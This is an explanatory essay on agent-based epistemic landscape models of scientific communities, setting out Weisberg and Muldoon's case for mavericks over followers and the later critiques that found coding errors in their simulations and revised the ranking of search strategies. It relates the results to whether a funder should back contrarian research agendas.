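# Epistemic landscape models of explorers, followers and mavericks in research

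## Research as search on a landscape

Epistemic landscape models are computer simulations of a scientific community choosing what to work on. The modeller represents the possible ways of studying a topic as points on a map, with heights that show how important their results would be. Simulated scientists then move around the map looking for high points. Some copy their neighbours, while others avoid whatever anyone has already tried. The models bear on whether a research field, or the people who fund it, should want some of its members to stay away from what everyone else is doing. A foundation faces this question when it decides whether to fund contrarian agendas in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

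Thoma's *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (2014) describes the idea that adventurous scientists point the way to fruitful areas, which others then work out in full. Thoma illustrates it with the textbook story of economics in the 1930s, in which John Maynard Keynes broke with the dominant school and younger economists such as John Hicks and Paul Samuelson supplied the formal models that Keynes's book lacked. Because this history happened only once, nobody can test whether economics would have moved faster with more economists like Keynes and fewer like Hicks.

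In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosophers Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) ran simulations of research communities with different mixes of researchers. They concluded that even a few mavericks make a community of followers far more productive, but later authors have largely rebutted this. Whether such a simulation is useful to a funder depends on its assumptions, so this section describes those first.

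### Simulated scientists

In an agent-based simulation, the programmer writes a rule of behaviour for each individual, or "agent", and the computer calculates what the group does without using an equation for the community as a whole. Each of Weisberg and Muldoon's agents has a position on the landscape, a memory of where it has been, and a rule for choosing its next move, which it applies once per cycle. Since the agents start in random places, a single run could be unrepresentative, so modellers repeat the same set-up many times (100 times in most of the 2009 experiments) and report averages.

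The method is attractive because it tracks individuals and the community at once. A choice that makes sense for one scientist can be bad for the field if everybody makes it, and that is hard to follow in one's head for 400 people over 1,000 rounds. The method's weakness is that the programmer chooses the rules and the map, and the computer only works out their consequences.

### A map borrowed from biology

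The map comes from the American geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 had to explain a very mathematical theory of evolution to general biologists. Dietrich and Skipper (2015) recount in *A Shifting Terrain* that Wright compared fitness to altitude. Each point on the map was a combination of genes, neighbouring combinations differed by a single gene, and fitter combinations stood higher. A French engineer, Armand Janet, had drawn a similar but inverted surface in 1895, on which selection pulled populations into the valleys, but Dietrich and Skipper argue that Wright developed the idea independently.

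Genes interact, so a gene that helps in one combination can do harm in another, and Wright therefore expected the surface to be very hilly. Skipper and Dietrich (2015), in *Sewall Wright's Adaptive Landscape*, give his estimates of about 10<sup>1000</sup> possible combinations and some 10<sup>800</sup> peaks. Natural selection pushes a population uphill to the nearest peak, where it stays even if that peak is low. To reach a higher one, Wright thought, a species needed a "trial and error mechanism on a grand scale" (quoted in Plutynski, *The Rise and Fall of the Adaptive Landscape?*).

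Weisberg and Muldoon adapt Wright's landscape by replacing populations with scientists and genes with ways of doing research. An **approach** to a topic consists of a research question, the instruments and techniques for gathering data, the methods for analysing them, and the background theory for interpreting them. The **epistemic landscape** holds all the approaches to one topic, with similar approaches close together. Each topic is fairly narrow, about what a specialised conference would cover. One of Weisberg and Muldoon's examples is how young children understand pretend play. A psychologist who keeps the question but changes the props, or replaces observation with experiment, moves to a different point on the same landscape.

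The height of a point represents the **significance** of its approach, meaning the importance of the truths it would yield. Truth alone would be a poor guide because many true findings, such as most null results in a laboratory's files, interest no one. Weisberg and Muldoon take no position on what makes a truth important, and assume only that everyone working on the topic judges importance in nearly the same way.

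The model also assumes that visiting an approach always reveals its full significance, takes one cycle and uses no resources, and that the approach is worth just as much afterwards. In *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg (2010) estimates that a realistic landscape would have hundreds of dimensions, but the model keeps only two, plus height.

Drawing the landscape in two dimensions might matter more than it seems to. Before the 1932 lecture, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher pointed out to Wright that with more dimensions there are more directions to step in, and fewer points are peaks in all of them. Wright granted, in a letter that Plutynski quotes, that extra dimensions improve the odds of an unbroken uphill path. If the same holds for research, a scientist who looks stuck on a two-dimensional map may have a way up that the map leaves out. Weisberg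 and Muldoon lean the other way, remarking that more complex landscapes often have additional local peaks. The disagreement is hard to settle because we know very little about the shape of the landscapes behind real science, as Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson point out in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015). They also doubt that distance on such a map has a clear meaning. If two genomes differ in one DNA base, for example, it makes little sense to ask whether a different mismatch at that base would put them closer together.

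### Climbing on a five-by-five grid

A small invented landscape makes the mechanics concrete. Each square below is an approach and each number is its significance.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **3** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **4** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

A **peak** is an approach more significant than all its neighbours, including diagonal ones. This grid has two peaks, D4 with a significance of 9 and B2 with a significance of 5. B2 is a local peak because D4 is higher.

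**Hill climbing** is the simplest search rule. The researcher moves to the highest neighbouring square if it beats the current one, and otherwise stops. A researcher who starts at A4 (worth 0) moves to B3 (2), then to B2 (5), and stays there. D4 is only two steps away and worth almost twice as much, but every square next to B2 is worth 2 or less, and the rule doesn't allow downward moves. A researcher who starts at E1 (0) moves through D2 (1) and D3 (3) to D4 (9). The two researchers are equally able and differ only in where they start. Of the 25 possible starting squares, 10 lead to the local peak and 15 to the highest one.

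Both of these researchers are **lone searchers**, who climb towards higher significance and ignore what anyone else has done. The other two types of researcher in the 2009 model consider which approaches their colleagues have tried. A **follower** prefers neighbouring approaches that others have already tried, if they look better than its own, and a **maverick** prefers neighbouring approaches that nobody has tried.

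Agents on a landscape know only the parts of the grid that they or others have visited. By contrast, in the earlier models of Philip Kitcher (1990) and Michael Strevens (2003), as Weisberg describes them, a scientist knows how likely each project is to succeed with a given number of people and how many people each project already has, and works out from this where one more person would help most.

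The two kinds of model suit different kinds of research. Kitcher and Strevens consider a race to one fixed goal, such as the structure of DNA, where discovering the same thing again is worth little. Weisberg and Muldoon want to describe the more ordinary case in which one group's result makes further work possible for the next. In their example, one team of chemists made new DNA-like building blocks, a second team assembled them into a strand, and a third computed the properties of the molecules.

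### Two meanings of dividing the labour

"Division of cognitive labour" is the usual name for the subject, and Alexander and colleagues noticed that it covers two different things. One is **spread of effort**: researchers work on different approaches, whatever their reasons for choosing them. The other is **strategy mix**: researchers use different rules to choose their approaches, so that some are followers, say, and some are mavericks. (Alexander and colleagues' own terms are "epistemic coordination" and "cognitive diversity".)

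Spread of effort and a mix of strategies can each occur without the other. The two lone searchers on the grid ended up on different peaks, so their effort was spread as much as two people's can be, but they both used the same strategy. If a lone searcher starts on E1 and a maverick on E5, the maverick may well move onto D4 in its first few moves, and then two people with different rules are working on the same approach.

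Kitcher and Strevens were explaining why scientists spread their effort across projects. All the scientists in their models choose in essentially the same way, and they spread out because a crowded project offers each newcomer less. A community made up entirely of mavericks also spreads out, because each member avoids the others' tracks. If such a community does well, that is evidence for spreading out but not for mixing mavericks with followers, and if anything it counts against adding followers. To support a mix of strategies, a modeller has to show that a mixed community beats every uniform one of the same size, which is a much more demanding test. Thoma draws nearly the same distinction and applies this test to the 2009 results.

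A foundation that pays three teams to pursue three different approaches is funding a spread of effort, even if all three team leaders are conventional in temperament. If it instead seeks out people who are drawn to whatever nobody else is doing, it is funding a mix of strategies, or trying to. An argument for spreading effort does not automatically justify mixing strategies, and much of the confusion about what these models imply comes from assuming that it does.

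### Four ways to keep score

Whether a community "does better" also depends on how the modeller measures success. Four measures recur in this literature. Weisberg and Muldoon introduced the first three, and Thoma introduced the last.

- **Time to find the peaks** is the number of cycles until at least one agent has stood on each peak. Some communities never get there, so an average time means little without the share of runs that succeeded.
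- **Coverage** is the share of approaches with positive significance that the community has visited. Weisberg and Muldoon call it "epistemic progress". A square worth 1 counts as much as a square worth 9.
- **Total approaches visited** includes the worthless ones. Weisberg and Muldoon use it to see how much activity of any kind is going on.
- **Share of total significance found** adds up the heights of the visited approaches and divides by the sum of all heights on the landscape. Thoma prefers it because it responds both to how many significant approaches the community finds and to how significant they are.

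These can disagree about who won. Take the two climbers from before, starting at A4 and E1, and compare them with two wanderers who start on the same squares, take no notice of height, and simply step onto an untried square each time. One wanderer goes from A4 through A3, A2, A1, B1 and C1 to C2. The other goes from E1 through E2, E3, D2, C3 and B4 to C5. After six steps the scores are:

| Measure | Two climbers | Two wanderers |
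|---|---|---|
| Time to find both peaks | 3 steps | neither found |
| Coverage (19 squares above zero) | 5 squares, 26% | 11 squares, 58% |
| Total approaches visited (25 squares) | 7 | 14 |
| Share of total significance (sum 49) | 20, or 41% | 16, or 33% |

The wanderers covered more than twice as much of the landscape as the climbers. But the climbers found a larger share of the significance, because they found the 9 and the 5, which the wanderers missed.

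Thoma's measure is probably a sensible compromise for most purposes, but it requires a stronger assumption about the significance values than the other three measures do. Because it adds heights up, anyone who uses it has to believe that a truth worth 9 is nine times as valuable as a truth worth 1. Weisberg and Muldoon say that only the order of the values matters in their model and that the absolute values mean little. Order is enough for hill climbing, which depends only on whether one square is higher than another, but it is not enough for a sum. Raising every positive height on the grid by one point keeps the squares in the same order, so the climbers take the same paths. But the climbers now score 25 out of 68 and the wanderers 27 out of 68, which reverses their ranking.

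Disagreements of this sort also occur in full-sized simulations. Alexander and colleagues ran communities of 200 agents on the two-peaked landscape of the 2009 model, with the follower rule working as intended. The followers found both peaks in 43 steps on average, and the mavericks in 49. But after 200 steps the followers had covered only 29% of the significant approaches, compared with 51% for the mavericks.

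## The Weisberg and Muldoon model and its case for mavericks

The 2009 model consists of one fixed map, three rules of movement and a few measurements. Most of the later disputes are about one of these parts, and some depend on a single comparison within a rule.

### The map

Weisberg and Muldoon used a square grid of 101 by 101 approaches (10,201 in all). The grid wraps around, so an agent who walks off the right-hand side comes back on the left. Most of the grid is flat ground with a significance of zero. Two smooth hills cover about a fifth of the area, judging by the number of squares Alexander and colleagues counted when they rebuilt the landscape.

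Each hill has the bell shape of a Gaussian function:

f(x, y) = A · exp(−[a(x − x<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + b(x − x<sub>0</sub>)(y − y<sub>0</sub>) + c(y − y<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup>])

Here A is the height of the top, (x<sub>0</sub>, y<sub>0</sub>) is its position, and a, b and c determine how quickly the ground falls away. One hill has its top at (25, 25), with a height of 0.75, a = 0.02, b = 0.01 and c = 0.02. The other has its top at (−5, −5), with a height of 0.70 and all three spread parameters at 0.01. Smaller spread parameters give gentler slopes, so the lower hill covers a little over twice as much ground. The two tops are 30 diagonal steps apart.

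Weisberg and Muldoon treat both peaks as approaches of maximum significance, but all eight squares around the higher peak are worth more than the lower peak. A community that has "found both peaks" has therefore found the best approach on the map and the best one in a different area, rather than the two best approaches.

Weisberg and Muldoon based the landscape's shape on general assumptions about research topics rather than on any particular science. They think that most topics have several approaches worth taking, that good approaches tend to resemble one another, and that these usually form more than one cluster.

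All agents start at random places on the flat ground. Visiting an approach uses no resources, always reveals its true value, and doesn't reduce that value. Weisberg and Muldoon acknowledge that in real science, a heavily worked area has little left to offer. They also say that a more complex model could separate finding a good approach from the further work of getting results out of it. Their own model includes only the finding, which matters because one would expect followers to be good at developing what others have found.

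### The three rules, step by step

Every agent leaves a mark on each approach it visits, and the mark roughly represents a publication. Followers and mavericks look for marks on the eight squares around their own and learn how significant each marked square is.

The table below shows an invented corner of a landscape with one small hill, which peaks at E3. A colleague has already visited C5, C4 and D4. One agent of each type starts at B3, on flat ground.

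| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 (start) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 1 (visited) | 3 (visited) | 4 | 3 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 (visited) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The lone searcher ignores the marks. In each cycle, it moves one square in the direction it is facing and compares the new square with the one it came from. If the new square is better, it moves forward again. If the two are equal, it stays where it is, but with a 2% chance of taking one more step in a random direction. If the new square is worse, it goes back and picks a new direction at random.

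Suppose the lone searcher at B3 faces east. In its first cycle it steps to C3 (worth 2), which beats B3 (0), so it steps again to D3 (4). In its second cycle it reaches the top at E3 (6) and, because this is another improvement, steps again to F3 (4). In its third cycle it finds lower ground further east, returns to F3 and turns. Alexander and colleagues regard the double step as a small error in the printed rule and note that the nested conditions are ambiguous. On their reading, a lone searcher on flat ground walks in a straight line and occasionally changes direction.

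The follower looks at the marked squares around it and moves to the best one if it is better than its current square. If none is better, it moves to an unmarked neighbouring square, or stops if there isn't one. If no neighbouring squares are marked, it moves at random.

From B3, the follower moves to C4 (1), the only marked neighbour, even though C3 is worth 2. It then moves to D4 (3). None of the marked squares around D4 is better than 3, so its third move takes it to one of six unmarked neighbours. It can't tell how high an unmarked square is, so it might just as well land on D5 (1) as on the top at E3. Its first two moves added nothing to the community's coverage, because the colleague had already found those squares.

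The maverick first checks whether its current square is at least as good as its previous one. If so, it moves to an unmarked neighbour, picking at random if there are several. If all its neighbours are marked, it moves to one that is better than its own square, or stops if there is none. If its current square is worse than its previous one, it goes back a step and picks a new direction.

At B3 the maverick has seven unmarked neighbours. Suppose it picks C3 (2). This is an improvement, so it picks again, from five unmarked neighbours, and happens to get C2 (1). C2 is worse than C3, so in its third cycle it goes back to C3. It has added two approaches to the community's coverage, and it can't pick C2 next because C2 is now marked.

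The name "maverick" is slightly misleading, because the model's mavericks are cautious hill climbers who avoid repeating work that they or others have done. The rule never makes them leap to a distant part of the map, and they turn back at once if they find themselves going downhill. If they do well, that is evidence for incremental progress without duplication, and only very indirectly for bold departures from the consensus.

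### Communities of a single type

Weisberg and Muldoon first gave each type of agent the landscape to itself. They ran each set-up for finding the peaks 100 times.

| | Lone searchers | Followers | Mavericks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which 10 agents found both peaks | 95% | 0% | 99% |
| Mean time to find both, when 10 agents did | 6,075 cycles | no successful runs | 80 cycles |
| Coverage with 400 agents | 0.24 after 500 cycles | 0.17 after 1,000 cycles | 0.90 after 200 cycles |

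Ten lone searchers usually succeeded in the end, but how long they took depended heavily on luck. The fastest successful run lasted 553 cycles and the slowest 43,004, with a median of 2,553. If a cycle is a day of research, as Weisberg and Muldoon suggest, the median is about seven years and the limit of 50,000 cycles is almost 137 years. In the five failed runs, all ten searchers had probably settled on the same peak. Doubling the group to 20 made every run succeed and halved the median time. Beyond 30 searchers, adding more did little to speed up the discovery of the peaks, but coverage kept growing in proportion to their number. Given 10,000 cycles, 400 searchers reached a coverage of 0.69.

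The followers made little progress. Only 3% of the groups of ten found at least one peak. With 200 followers, 60% of groups found a peak and 12% found both. The groups that found both took only 56 cycles on average, which suggests that some of their members had started at the foot of a hill. Plots of the followers' paths support this. Followers who started near a hill climbed it in clusters, and some got stuck partway up because they were following one another. Most of those who started further away never reached a hill and kept circling on their own trails or their neighbours'.

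Mavericks found the peaks quickly even in small numbers. Twenty of them found both peaks in every run. A hundred took 37 cycles on average to do so and 200 took 33, so adding more mavericks soon made little difference to speed. Coverage depended much more on the number of mavericks. Ten covered only 10% of the significant approaches after 200 cycles and 12% after 500, because they climbed so efficiently that they reached the peaks before seeing much else. After 200 cycles, 100 mavericks had covered 55% and 200 had covered 75%.

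Coding errors handicapped both the lone searchers and the followers, so the gaps between the types in these results are much too wide. The gaps make it seem that paying attention to others' work can be either very good or very bad for a community, depending on what its members do with the information. In *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2018) rewrote the simulation in another programming language and got the same ranking, with 400 mavericks covering almost 0.80. But they reproduced the follower rule as the original program applied it, which differed slightly from the printed rule. Matching the 2009 figures therefore rules out a fault in the original programming software but doesn't show that the followers behaved as the 2009 paper describes.

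### Adding mavericks to a community of followers

The case for mavericks in a real research community depends on the results for mixed groups, because nobody expects a whole field to consist of mavericks. Weisberg and Muldoon ran three experiments with such groups.

In the first experiment, Weisberg and Muldoon added a single maverick to 400 followers and ran the simulation for 1,000 cycles. Coverage rose by 0.02 on average, and the community visited 232 more approaches in total. Both increases were statistically significant, but adding another follower instead made no significant difference.

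In the second experiment, Weisberg and Muldoon added mavericks ten at a time to groups of 10 to 400 followers and measured coverage after 500 cycles. Ten mavericks raised the coverage of 100 followers from 0.07 to 0.15, and that of 400 followers from 0.17 to 0.28. They mistakenly report these as increases of 214% and 165%. Those figures are the new coverage as a percentage of the old (0.15 ÷ 0.07 = 2.14), so the increases are 114% and 65%. These are still large effects for ten extra people, especially in the group of 400, where the mavericks make up less than 3% of the community. But they are much smaller than the printed figures, on which Weisberg and Muldoon base their claim that a few mavericks massively boost a community's productivity.

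In their third experiment, Weisberg and Muldoon kept the community at 400 and replaced some of the followers with mavericks. This time they counted the total approaches visited in 500 cycles. Followers alone visited slightly more than 1,000, which Thoma calculates as about three new approaches each. As the share of mavericks rose from 2% to 10%, the total tripled and then quadrupled. At 40% mavericks, the community visited about 90% of the landscape.

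### Do mavericks stimulate followers?

Adding mavericks should increase coverage because they explore ground of their own, but Weisberg and Muldoon make the stronger claim that mavericks also make followers more productive. In their proposed mechanism, a maverick crosses the flat ground near a stranded follower and climbs a hill, marking the squares it visits. The follower now has marked squares next to it that are better than its own, and it can climb from one to the next. Weisberg later described this as mavericks "unlocking" approaches that followers would otherwise have avoided.

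Weisberg and Muldoon's main argument that mavericks stimulate followers compares two gains in their second experiment. If the mavericks had done all the extra work themselves, the gain should have been the same for every group, or slightly smaller for larger groups, which had already covered more of the landscape. But adding ten mavericks produced a gain of 0.08 in a group of 100 followers and 0.11 in a group of 400. Weisberg and Muldoon conclude that the followers must have contributed the difference, and that they contributed more when there were more of them to stimulate.

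Another result in the same paper weakens this argument considerably. Ten mavericks with no followers reached a coverage of 0.12 after 500 cycles, which is more than they added to either group of followers. The coverage that 100 followers and ten mavericks achieved separately adds up to 0.19, but together they covered 0.15. For 400 followers the sum is 0.29, and the mixed group covered 0.28. Some overlap between the two types would explain why the mixed groups fell short, and these results could have occurred without any follower doing better than before. The coverage that mavericks added did rise from 0.08 with 100 followers to 0.11 with 400, which fits the idea of stimulation, but this is a small difference on which to base a claim about how communities work.

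The total number of approaches visited is no better as evidence, because the mavericks could have made the extra visits themselves. Weisberg and Muldoon reason that followers must account for most of the increase, since mavericks soon settle on the peaks. Some mavericks do reach the peaks quickly, but the published times record only when the first agents got there, and the others may have wandered on the flat ground for much longer. In a community with 10% mavericks, a quadrupled total means roughly 3,000 extra approaches, or about 75 for each of the 40 mavericks, who had 500 moves each. The single maverick in the first experiment had 1,000 moves, so it could have made all 232 additional visits.

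Settling the question requires counting the two types separately, which Weisberg and Muldoon did not do. Alexander and colleagues did this with followers who obeyed the printed rule. They added between 10 and 50 mavericks to groups of 100 to 400 followers, ran each combination 100 times, and recorded what share of the significant approaches each type had covered after 1,000 steps. The followers did no better with mavericks around. A hundred followers covered 0.23 of the significant approaches alone and 0.21 with 50 mavericks. The mavericks, however, did worse when there were more followers. Fifty mavericks covered 0.19 alongside 100 followers but only 0.12 alongside 400. Alexander and colleagues comment that, if anything, the followers seem to get in the mavericks' way.

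Mavericks may still have stimulated some followers in the 2009 simulations by freeing them, but those followers needed freeing because a programming error had trapped them. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto tried two repaired versions of the follower rule and still think that mavericks lead followers to better ground. However, they seem to base this on results for the community as a whole, which can't show whether progress came from stimulated followers or from the mavericks' own work. Given the separate counts, the stimulation claim is probably wrong for followers that work as intended, at least on this landscape.

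### Why not have only mavericks?

Even if mavericks did stimulate followers, that would not show that a community should contain followers. The abstract of the 2009 paper describes mixed communities as "ideal in many research domains". Thoma was struck by how poorly this fits the paper's own results. In the experiment with 400 agents, the total number of approaches visited seems to rise with every increase in the share of mavericks, and it is highest when all the agents are mavericks. Weisberg and Muldoon did not report how coverage changes with the share of mavericks, but Thoma compares their results across experiments and finds the same pattern. The mixed group of 410 reached a coverage of 0.28, while 400 mavericks reached 0.90 in less than half the time.

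Weisberg accepted the point in the 2010 chapter, which states that all-maverick communities do better than mixed ones of the same size. Aydinonat, Reijula and Ylikoski (2020), in *Argumentative Landscapes*, also highlight the all-maverick community's success as a striking result of the model. So the 2009 results support only a spread of effort, not a mix of strategies.

Thoma also asks why anyone would choose to be a follower if mavericks are so much better at making significant discoveries, since scientists presumably want to make them. Yet a large share of real scientists do build on work that has already proved fruitful, which Thoma takes as a sign that the model misrepresents them. Hicks, for example, built on Keynes's ideas without repeating Keynes's work. In the model, though, followers spend much of their time on approaches that others have already visited, which is worth nothing to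 the community.

Weisberg and Muldoon offer two reasons for keeping followers. The first draws on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who described most research as "puzzle solving", the patient working out of details within an accepted framework. Weisberg and Muldoon suggest that followers are well suited to this work and explore every last corner of the landscape, while mavericks are not the people to add one more decimal place to a known constant. The results don't support this. Four hundred followers visited about a tenth of the landscape in 500 cycles, and mavericks explored far more. Agents in the model also can't add a decimal place, because the first visit to an approach reveals everything it has to offer. Real fields may well need this kind of work, but that is an additional assumption, not a finding of the simulation.

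### What if mavericks cost more?

Their second reason is that mavericks may cost more than followers. Followers can borrow techniques, equipment and background research from their neighbours, while mavericks avoid what others have done and so have to do more for themselves. If so, Weisberg and Muldoon argue, the best community for a given budget has many followers and a few mavericks. They left costs out of the 2009 model, even though the paper's main recommendation depends on them.

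Weisberg and Muldoon call their conclusions about mixed communities tentative and dependent on the extra assumption about cost. They write that the best balance is hard to determine without adding considerably more detail to the model. They also warn that "it would be premature to draw quantitative conclusions from the models" before further work has relaxed the idealisations. Any calculation with their figures is therefore a check on the argument, not an estimate for real science.

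With that caveat, the published figures allow a rough test of how much more expensive mavericks would have to be. The calculation is not Weisberg and Muldoon's own. Let a follower cost 1 unit and a maverick c units. A group of 400 followers and 10 mavericks then costs 400 + 10c, and a group of 100 mavericks costs 100c. The two cost the same when

100c = 400 + 10c, so c = 400 ÷ 90 ≈ 4.4.

The group of 100 mavericks is cheaper than the group of followers as long as one maverick costs less than about 4.4 followers. The mavericks also cover about twice as much, 0.55 against 0.28, in 200 cycles instead of 500.

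At a price of 4.4 the mixed group is still not good value, because it covers half as much as the same money spent on mavericks alone. It is fairer to compare the prices of groups that cover the same amount, 0.28. Ten mavericks covered 0.10 after 200 cycles and 100 covered 0.55, so by linear interpolation about 45 would cover 0.28. If a maverick costs c times as much as a follower, 45 mavericks cost the same as the mixed group when 45c = 400 + 10c. On the 2009 figures, then, this mix becomes cheaper only when a maverick costs more than about 11 followers. Somebody who needs a new laboratory might cost that much more than somebody who can share an existing one, but it seems implausible as a general difference between original and conventional researchers.

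Weisberg came to a similar result by simulation. In the 2010 chapter, the community has a fixed pool of resources, from which a follower uses one unit per cycle and a maverick uses ten. In most scenarios the all-maverick community still covered the most ground, even though it ran out of resources much sooner. Weisberg and his students had expected a mixed community to do best. A mix did best only when resources were so scarce that an all-maverick community could last just 25 cycles or so, and even then the best mix contained many more mavericks than they had expected. Weisberg concluded that research costs can't fully explain why real communities are mixed.

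However, all these figures depend on followers who barely move. The 2010 chapter repeats the follower results of the 2009 paper, so its simulations of cost presumably contain the same coding error. With working followers, the cost argument looks much stronger. In the repaired simulations by Alexander and colleagues, 10 mavericks covered 0.08 of the significant approaches after 200 steps and 100 covered 0.37, compared with the 0.29 already mentioned for 200 followers. By the same interpolation as before, about 75 mavericks match 200 followers. Followers then reach that coverage more cheaply if a maverick costs more than two or three of them, which is a much more realistic price difference.

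This last comparison is between uniform groups, so it shows that followers can be worth their cost but not that a community should mix the two types. The evidence for mixing comes from Pöyhönen's *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (2016). According to Aydinonat and colleagues, once the model has working followers and even a slight cost of exploration, a mixed community does best, instead of an all-maverick one. Pöyhönen adds that a diversity of strategies helps only when the community's problems are difficult enough.

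## Coding errors and what changed when they were corrected

In the 2009 results, ten lone searchers took an average of 6,075 cycles to find both peaks on a map of only 10,201 squares. To check whether that was slow, Alexander and colleagues simulated ten random walkers on the same map. On flat ground, a random walker steps onto any of the eight neighbouring squares with equal probability. When it reaches a hill, it climbs straight to the top and stays there. The ten walkers found both peaks in 4,944 of 5,000 runs and needed 249 steps on average.

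The walkers had one unfair advantage, because they could tell which way was uphill, while a lone searcher has to find out by trial and error. Alexander and colleagues point out that this can hardly explain a 24-fold difference, and they also tested a rule without that advantage. Each agent picked a direction at the start and kept walking in a straight line, ignoring the hills. On a grid that wraps around, almost every such line eventually crosses every square. Ten of these agents found both peaks in 99.8% of runs, taking 1,855 steps on average, less than a third of the lone searchers' time.

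A rule that uses information about height should not perform so much worse than one that ignores it, so Alexander and colleagues read the original program, which Weisberg and Muldoon had made available. They found one error in the lone searcher's rule and another in the follower's.

### Lone searchers that stood still

The published rule for lone searchers begins every cycle with a step forward, but the program left this step out and started by comparing the searcher's current square with its previous one. On flat ground both squares are worth zero, and in that case the searcher had a 2% chance of stepping in a random direction and otherwise stayed where it was. A lone searcher on flat ground therefore moved about once every 50 cycles.

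Mavericks had no such delay. The 2009 paper compares their coverage with that of the lone searchers after 200 cycles. By then a maverick could have moved up to 200 times, while a lone searcher still on flat ground had moved about four times. The delay is more than enough to explain the lone searchers' slow search for the peaks. At one step every 50 cycles, even the random walkers' 249 steps would take about 12,450 cycles, twice as long as the lone searchers took.

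### Followers that chased their own tails

The error in the follower's rule was a single symbol. According to the 2009 paper, a follower moves to a marked neighbouring square if that square is *better* than its own, but the program only required it to be *at least as good*. This made a great difference on flat ground, where all squares are equally worthless. The program also did not distinguish a follower's own marks from anyone else's, so a follower there could move back to squares it had marked itself.

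Suppose a follower starts at C3 on flat ground, with no other agents nearby.

| Cycle | Follower is at | Marked neighbours | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C3 | none | picks a neighbour at random, say D3 |
| 2 | D3 | C3, worth 0 | 0 is at least as good as 0, so it goes back to C3 |
| 3 | C3 | D3, worth 0 | 0 is at least as good as 0, so it goes back to D3 |
| 4 | D3 | C3, worth 0 | goes back to C3, and so on for ever |

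Under the printed rule, the follower would leave this path in the second cycle. C3 is no better than D3, so the follower would move to one of the seven unmarked squares around D3 and keep exploring.

A follower avoids the loop if its first step takes it onto a hill, because the square behind it is then lower and it doesn't go back. This is why the 2009 followers found the peaks either very quickly or never. The few that started beside a hill could climb it, while most of the others spent the whole run moving back and forth between two squares.

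The effects of the faulty code were visible in the 2009 paper, where the plot of 300 followers shows mostly tiny back-and-forth paths. Weisberg and Muldoon took this to be a weakness of following as a strategy. Thoma noticed how little new ground each follower covered and also looked for the cause in the design of the rule. With the code corrected, followers can still get stuck eventually, when marked squares of equal value surround them, but by then they have usually seen much more of the map.

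### The corrected comparison

Alexander and colleagues then ran communities of each type with the rules working as intended, repeating each set-up 100 times.

| | Lone searchers | Mavericks | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which 10 agents found both peaks | 100% | 75% | 79% |
| Mean time to find both, when 10 agents did | 107 steps | 121 steps | 123 steps |
| Mean time to find both, 100 agents | 42 steps | 54 steps | 52 steps |
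| Coverage after 200 steps, 10 agents | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Coverage after 200 steps, 100 agents | 67% | 37% | 23% |
| Coverage after 200 steps, 200 agents | 84% | 51% | 29% |

After the corrections, the lone searchers rank first on every measure. Mavericks still explore more of the landscape than followers, but they no longer find the peaks faster.

The corrections undermine the case for mavericks and also the case for learning from other scientists. Weisberg and Muldoon had blamed the lone searchers' poor results on their inability to learn from one another. Thoma, too, took the mavericks' lead over them as evidence that scientists do better when they take some account of what others have done. With the errors removed, the lone searchers do best of the three communities on this map, even though they ignore each other completely. Their effort is still well spread because they start in different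 places and wander independently. So the model gives no reason to think that researchers must keep track of one another to spread out.

The lone searchers have a modest lead in time but a very large one in coverage, a measure that favours wandering. Pöyhönen criticises coverage because a community can score well by exploring approaches of little value, but concedes that this is mainly a problem on landscapes with many poor local peaks, and the 2009 map has no such peaks.

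### Why mavericks cover so little

Mavericks score low partly because they stop when they reach a peak. A hundred of them had covered 36.95% of the significant approaches after 200 steps and 36.99% after 500, so nearly all had stopped by step 200. A maverick that climbs a hill and stops covers only a narrow strip of it. The map has roughly 2,000 significant approaches, so the 8.8% that ten mavericks covered in 500 steps comes to about 18 each.

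But stopping can't explain why mavericks do worse than lone searchers, because in these simulations all three types stay on a peak once they find it. Ten lone searchers covered 27% in 500 steps, or about 55 squares each, so they must have taken much longer routes to the top. This is probably because a lone searcher keeps going in the same direction as long as the ground rises at all, even when it is moving mostly across the slope, so it climbs inefficiently but explores more of the hill.

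The corrected simulations also contain a puzzle. Alexander and colleagues report no error in the maverick's rule, yet their mavericks do clearly worse than those of 2009:

| Mavericks | 2009 program | Corrected simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which 10 found both peaks | 99% | 75% |
| Mean time to find both, when 10 did | 80 | 121 |
| Mean time, 100 mavericks | 37 | 54 |
| Mean time, 200 mavericks | 33 | 49 |
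| Coverage after 200 steps, 100 mavericks | 55% | 37% |

The times differ by a factor of about 1.5 at every group size, which seems more likely to come from a difference in how the two programs carry out the rule than from chance. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's description of the original code may explain the difference. They say its mavericks compared the neighbouring squares with their own, whereas the printed rule has them compare their own square with the previous one. If that description is accurate, the 2009 mavericks could tell which way was uphill before they moved, but the description may just be loosely worded.

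The mavericks' 25% failure rate is more likely due to the printed stopping rule than to all ten ending up on the same peak, which happened to the ten random walkers in only about 1% of runs. Under the printed rule, a maverick stops when all the neighbouring patches are marked and none is better, even on worthless ground. Some mavericks probably stopped there because their own trails surrounded them.

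The exact figures for mavericks are uncertain until somebody reconciles the two programs, but the new ranking doesn't depend on them. Even the 2009 figure of 55% coverage for 100 mavericks is below the 67% that 100 lone searchers covered in the same number of steps after their code was corrected.

### Counting the two types separately

Alexander and colleagues used the corrected follower code when they counted each type's coverage separately, so the coding error can't have distorted those counts. A hundred followers covered 23% of the significant approaches on their own and 21% with 50 mavericks present, so the community's gain came from the mavericks' own work. The mavericks covered less as the number of followers rose.

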